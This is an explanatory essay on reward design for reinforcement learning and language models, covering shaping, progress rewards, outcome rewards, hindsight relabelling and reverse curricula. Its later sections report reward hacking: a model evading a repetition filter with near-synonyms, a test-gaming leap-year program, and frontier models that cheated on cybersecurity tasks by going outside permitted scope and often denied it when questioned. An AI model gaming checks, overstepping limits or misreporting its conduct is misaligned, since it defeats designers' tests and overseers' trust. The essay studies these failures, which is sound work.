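Ignoring length has risks too, because a model may earn the reward by rambling. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation anywhere in their output, and added a length penalty to prevent this.

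In one experiment in *Stop Summation*, a model got around a hand-written rule of this kind. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers and doubled step scores. Highly repetitive answers were first marked correct at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The researchers then changed the rule so that repetitive answers earned nothing, even if they were correct. But their program detected only identical stretches of text, so the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, and training still collapsed.

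### A bonus for checking

Language models increasingly work as agents that search for information, run programs and revise their drafts. A designer might reward such an agent for good habits, such as using a tool or checking its work before submitting it. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) examines when these rewards are safe. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what the model does next. Yi and Song's harness selects from seven operations, including retrieving information, calling a tool, checking, revising and submitting.

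Every task in this setting ends after a limited number of steps, and rewards are not discounted. Potential-based shaping still leaves the best policies unchanged, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the task. The proof uses the same telescoping sum as before.

Rewarding an operation directly has no such guarantee. In their one-decision counterexample, submitting leads to a good result worth 1, and checking leads to a bad result worth 0. If checking also earns a bonus above 1, the best policy is to check.

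This case is artificial, since a check rarely ruins the work, but smaller bonuses can also distort behaviour. With a bonus of 0.1 per check and a limit of 20 operations, an agent with a finished draft does best by checking it 19 times, then submitting it. A designer could instead use the share of tests the current draft passes as the potential. Fixing a bug would then earn a reward, and rechecking the same draft would earn nothing.

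Yi and Song set this potential to zero everywhere, so they did not test it. They trained the harness on recorded runs, giving more weight to those that ended with a better result than other runs of the same task. The harness learned to check more often without any bonus for checking. In coding tasks, the share of runs with a check before submission rose from 0% to 17.8%, and the average quality score rose from 0.712 to 0.812. Forcing a check before every submission left the coding score unchanged. The learned harness beat forced checking in five of eight kinds of task.

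This suggests that checks help at some moments and waste effort at others, a difference that a fixed bonus can't account for. But the coding result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score gave some credit for testing and checking. The researchers had switched to this score after a stricter one left almost no room for improvement.

### Rewarding progress

A process reward model usually scores how good a step looks. Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024 to reward progress instead. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method measures a step by its *advantage*, which here means how much the step changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of solving a problem:

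| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0.3 | 0 |
| Find a useful substitution | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Make an arithmetic error | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Notice and correct the error | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Finish correctly | 1 | 0.3 |

Restating the question now earns no reward, however often the model does it. Making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it earns no net reward, because the loss of 0.6 cancels the gain. The rewards add up to 0.7, which is the final probability of success minus the initial one.

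This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and the chance of success as the potential. That potential is close to the one Klassen recommends, the value of a state under the best policy. At the end of an answer, the chance of success equals the result, 1 or 0. Adding the progress rewards to the task reward *R* therefore gives a total of 2*R* minus the starting chance of success, which ranks all answers to a question in the same order as *R*.

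The argument holds only if the true result is used at the end. In practice, a learned model estimates the chances, and it may wrongly give "Thank you" a 0.9. If the program used that estimate as the final potential, the language model would earn 0.6 for saying thank you. If the program instead uses the result of checking the answer, or sets the final potential to zero as Grześ recommends, the 0.9 cancels out and the mistake can mislead the language model only temporarily.

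It also matters that the reward is an absolute difference. StepWiser, a newer method in the same survey, scores each piece of reasoning by the relative change in the success rate and uses these scores to train a model that judges steps. If a reward summed these relative changes, going from 0.1 to 0.2 would count as a gain of 100% and falling back to 0.1 as a loss of 50%. A model could then keep gaining reward by repeatedly making and correcting errors.

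The clearest argument that language models need dense rewards comes from tasks they almost never solve at first. In the experiment with the film quotation, Clay and colleagues first rewarded only the complete quotation. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time before training made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it, while a model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They then based the reward on how many small edits would turn the output into the quotation, so a near miss earned more than an unrelated sentence. For a problem from AIME 2025, they gave partial credit for any of five valid parts of the known solution.

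Clay and colleagues conclude that a reward that is both dense and correct can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before, but a sparse reward cannot. Their reward was correct because they knew the solution and wrote the partial credit for that one problem. For thousands of problems, someone would have to write partial credit for each one or let another model estimate progress.

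## Is it safer to reward only the outcome?

If designers reward only the outcome, no bonus can draw the agent away from the task. An outcome reward leaves the method open, so the agent may find a solution its designers would never have suggested. But the agent has to achieve the outcome before it gets any reward, and designers can still make mistakes in the test for success.

### Go without human moves

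AlphaGo Zero is the classic success of this approach. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how the program learned Go with a reward of +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it, and no reward for capturing stones or surrounding territory. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

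After three hours of training, the program focused on capturing stones, much like human beginners. A bonus for captures would have encouraged this style, but with winning as the only reward, the program eventually stopped playing this way. It rediscovered standard professional corner sequences and later preferred variations that nobody had known before. Unlike all previous programs, it was also allowed to fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive.

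Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and used some handcrafted features.

However, AlphaGo Master used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so it also learned from wins and losses. The match suggests that human examples can hold a program back, but it did not test a shaping reward.

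### Why Go suits an outcome reward

When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, even if both sides play at random. AlphaGo Zero therefore had wins and losses to compare from the start, even though it was rewarded only at the end of each game. The robot in the twenty rooms, by contrast, needed 2.1 million actions on average to earn its first reward. AlphaGo Zero also faced an opponent that improved as fast as it did. If it had started out against Lee Sedol, it would have lost every game and learned next to nothing.

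The rules of Go are exact, so the program could calculate the position after any sequence of moves. It ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and this search usually chose better moves than the network did on its own. The network learned from the search at every position as well as from the final result. Exact rules also let the program practice quickly, at about 19 complete games a second.

Even defining the winner of a Go game took some care. Under the scoring rules people use, the result can be unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so Silver and colleagues used the Tromp-Taylor rules during training instead.

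AlphaGo Zero's training depended on people having written down exactly what counts as a legal move and a win, even though DeepMind (2017) described the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Nobody can write such exact rules for a car journey. Mathematics and programming come closer because a computer can check many of the answers, and DeepSeek-R1 used outcome rewards for those tasks.

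### Learning from a missed shot

Many tasks have no opponent to supply early wins. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents another way to learn from failure, using the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Their agent receives a goal as an input along with the state. Its reward is −1 at every step until it meets the goal and 0 once it does. Suppose a robot has to push a box to within 7 cm of the 60 cm mark on a table, but after four steps the box has only reached 30 cm:

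| Step | Position of the box after the step | Reward if the goal is 60 cm | Reward if the goal is 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 20 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 30 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step has the same reward, so the agent cannot tell which pushes were useful. The program stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once as if the goal had been 30 cm. In the second copy the last push succeeds, and Q-learning can pass this success back to the earlier pushes. Since one network handles all goals, learning to reach 30 cm also helps it learn to reach 60 cm. The method needs an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

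Relabelling adds no bonus, because −1 and 0 are the correct rewards for a robot whose goal is 30 cm. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved patterns of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible patterns). With relabelling, it solved patterns of 50 bits (about 10¹⁵). With relabelling, a simulated robot arm also learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The same algorithm learned none of these tasks without relabelling.

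Relabelling can mislead an agent when luck decides the outcome. Suppose a lever lights a red or a green lamp with equal probability, and the agent aims for red in 50 episodes and green in another 50. It gets red in 25 of the 50 episodes where it aimed for red. Relabelling then adds all 50 episodes in which the red lamp came on, each as a success. The stored data for red now contain 75 successes in 100 episodes, so the lever appears to produce red 75% of the time when the true rate is 50%.

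### Shaped and sparse rewards compared

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with

λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

where d is the object's distance from the goal before an action and d′ the distance after it. They tried λ = 0 and 1 and p = 1 and 2. With these rewards, the arm learned none of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances or adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object did not help.

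In some of these experiments, the agent learned not to touch the box. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose λ = 1, p = 2, and the box is 0.3 metres from the goal. Pushing it 0.1 metres closer earns 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, and pushing it 0.1 metres further away loses 0.07. An untrained agent that is equally likely to do either loses 0.01 per push on average, so it does better to leave the box alone. The sparse reward does not penalise a push in the wrong direction.

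The comparison counts against these simple distance rewards more than against shaping in general. The distance reward replaced the task reward instead of adding to it. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, objected that the shaping was not potential-based and asked which method would do better if both had the same subgoals. The experiments do not answer that. Popov and colleagues had also needed a more elaborate set of rewards before their arm could stack bricks.

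### Starting near the goal

Relabelling works only with situations the agent has already reached. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot arm that cannot grasp an object learns nothing about placing it on a shelf. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already met this problem when training an arm to lift a box, and started half the episodes with the box in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if the goal was sometimes on the table.

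*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the method of starting training near the goal. In one example, a robot has to put a ring on a peg. If its reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, it learns to put the ring down next to the peg. The method instead keeps a yes-or-no reward and starts training near a state in which the task is complete. It finds new starting positions by making short random movements from there, and keeps those from which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The starting positions gradually move farther from the completed task.

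In the twenty-room example, training would start in room twenty. Suppose each attempt ends as soon as the robot takes a wrong door. On average, it makes one wrong guess before it finds the exit and learns that door. The next attempts start in room nineteen, where the correct door leads to a room the robot already knows how to leave. Working back to room one takes an average of 230 actions, 20 for the wrong guesses and 210 for the successful runs. Without the easier starts, Q-learning needs about 4.2 million. Only reaching the exit is rewarded, so the robot still earns nothing by walking laps.

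Changing where episodes start does not change the reward. If training includes the usual starting state, a policy that is best from every starting state in training is also best from that one. But the designer must be able to put the agent in any chosen state, and random movements from the goal must lead to useful starting positions. The second condition fails in the twenty rooms because no door leads from room twenty back to room nineteen.

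Demonstrations can supply the missing starting positions. In *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019), training starts near the end of recorded demonstrations and gradually covers more of the task. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) adds a second stage that extends training to starting positions outside the demonstrations.

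Aphale and Singh compared training from the usual start with training that also used easier starts. All the agents had sparse rewards, and those in the PointMaze and robot-arm tasks used hindsight relabelling in both conditions. The table shows median success from the usual start at the end of training:

| Task | Usual start only | With easier starts |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze Medium | 62% | 63% |
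| PointMaze Large | 19% | 30% |
| MiniGrid MultiRoom | 0% | 100% |
| MiniGrid DoorKey | 46% | 95% |
| Lifting an object to a point in the air | 0% | 100% |
| Meta-World PickPlace | 2% | 73% |

The easier starts also have to last long enough. In one test, some goals were on the table and others were high in the air. When the program withdrew the easier starts at the same pace for both groups, the arm learned to reach only the goals on the table. It learned to reach both when the program set a separate pace for each goal, based on recent successes and failures.

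These methods put human knowledge in the starting positions instead of the reward. In three of the tasks, Aphale and Singh also took the positions from successful runs by planners and scripts, so a program could already do the task. If such a run includes a detour, the agent may learn the detour first, but the reward does not favour it, so better exploration could still correct it. The method is also limited on physical robots, because someone would have to put every object back in place to restore a chosen state.

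### Passing the tests without solving the problem

All these methods assume that the check for success is right. Even the robot arm's yes-or-no measure depended on a judgement about how close an object had to be to the goal, which was set at 7 cm for pushing and 20 cm for sliding. One reviewer asked whether the 20 cm figure was a mistake, since the robot in the video looked much more accurate.

An agent can exploit a bad check even if no one has added a bonus, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Suppose a language model has to write a program that recognises leap years, and the reward is 1 if the program passes four tests: 1900 is not a leap year, 2000 is, 2023 is not and 2024 is. A program that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else passes all four, but it gets 2028 wrong. It receives the same reward as a correct program, so the outcome reward doesn't favour either.

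More tests would catch this program, but the harder the task, the larger the share of cheats they must catch. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 10% of attempts and can always write a program that fools the visible tests. If hidden tests catch a fraction *q* of the cheats and give them 0, cheating earns 1 − *q* on average. Honest work earns 0.1, so it earns more than cheating only if the hidden tests catch over 90% of cheats. If the model solves the task in 1% of attempts, they must catch over 99%. Giving caught cheats −1 instead of 0 would lower the first threshold to 45%, but it would also penalize any honest program that the tests wrongly flagged.

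An agent can also get the right answer by using information it shouldn't have. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases in which an agent passes an evaluation with information it was not meant to have and would not have in a realistic setting, for example by looking up a published solution. Better tests of the answer would not catch this, because the answer is correct.

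### How often finished models cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published rates of cheating by AI models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated in some runs, though no prompt told them to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Models often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards. The institute used another language model to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

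Xbow, a company whose AI agents have permission to probe clients' systems for security holes, reported similar behaviour by its own agents in internal testing, according to Axios.

The institute's rates do not show which training rewards caused the cheating, because the models also differ in other ways. A low rate could mean that a model's outcome checks were hard to exploit, or that later training discouraged cheating. Researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards to tell these explanations apart.

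A flawed outcome check could do harm well beyond the task it was written for, because a model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse on others. The essay *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models went on to write about establishing dictatorships and to encourage harmful actions. According to the essay, a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in training found that telling the model that the bad data was bad could stop the cheating from spreading to other misaligned behaviour. If so, the effect depends partly on how the model interprets the cheating, and not only on which actions earned a reward.

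### Do dense rewards lead to less hacking?

Shihab and colleagues report 18.7% less hacking with dense rewards than with sparse ones. They varied how dense the reward was, how well it matched the true objective and how complex it was, and ran each of the eight combinations 15 times in each of five environments, for a total of 600 runs. How well the reward matched the objective mattered more than density, with 31.2% less hacking when the match was good.

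This design could separate the effect of density from the effect of a bad objective. But the paper does not explain how the researchers made a reward denser without changing how well it matched the objective. Adding a bonus for progress, for example, would usually change both. The paper also lists only three custom environments, although this experiment used five.

The detectors may also be biased against sparse rewards. One of the six treats sudden jumps in reward as a sign of tampering, but a legitimate success under a sparse reward also produces a sudden jump. In an episode with 99 rewards of 0 and a final reward of 1, the last reward is about ten standard deviations above the average. Another detector uses the ratio between the proxy reward and the true reward, which has no meaningful value when both are zero.

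The paper's larger survey of existing environments covers 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, with ten runs of each combination. If every algorithm ran in every environment, that is about 20 episodes per run, yet the paper reports that hacking typically emerged between episodes 200 and 800. With so much unexplained, the 18.7% is weak evidence that dense rewards are safer or that outcome rewards are riskier.
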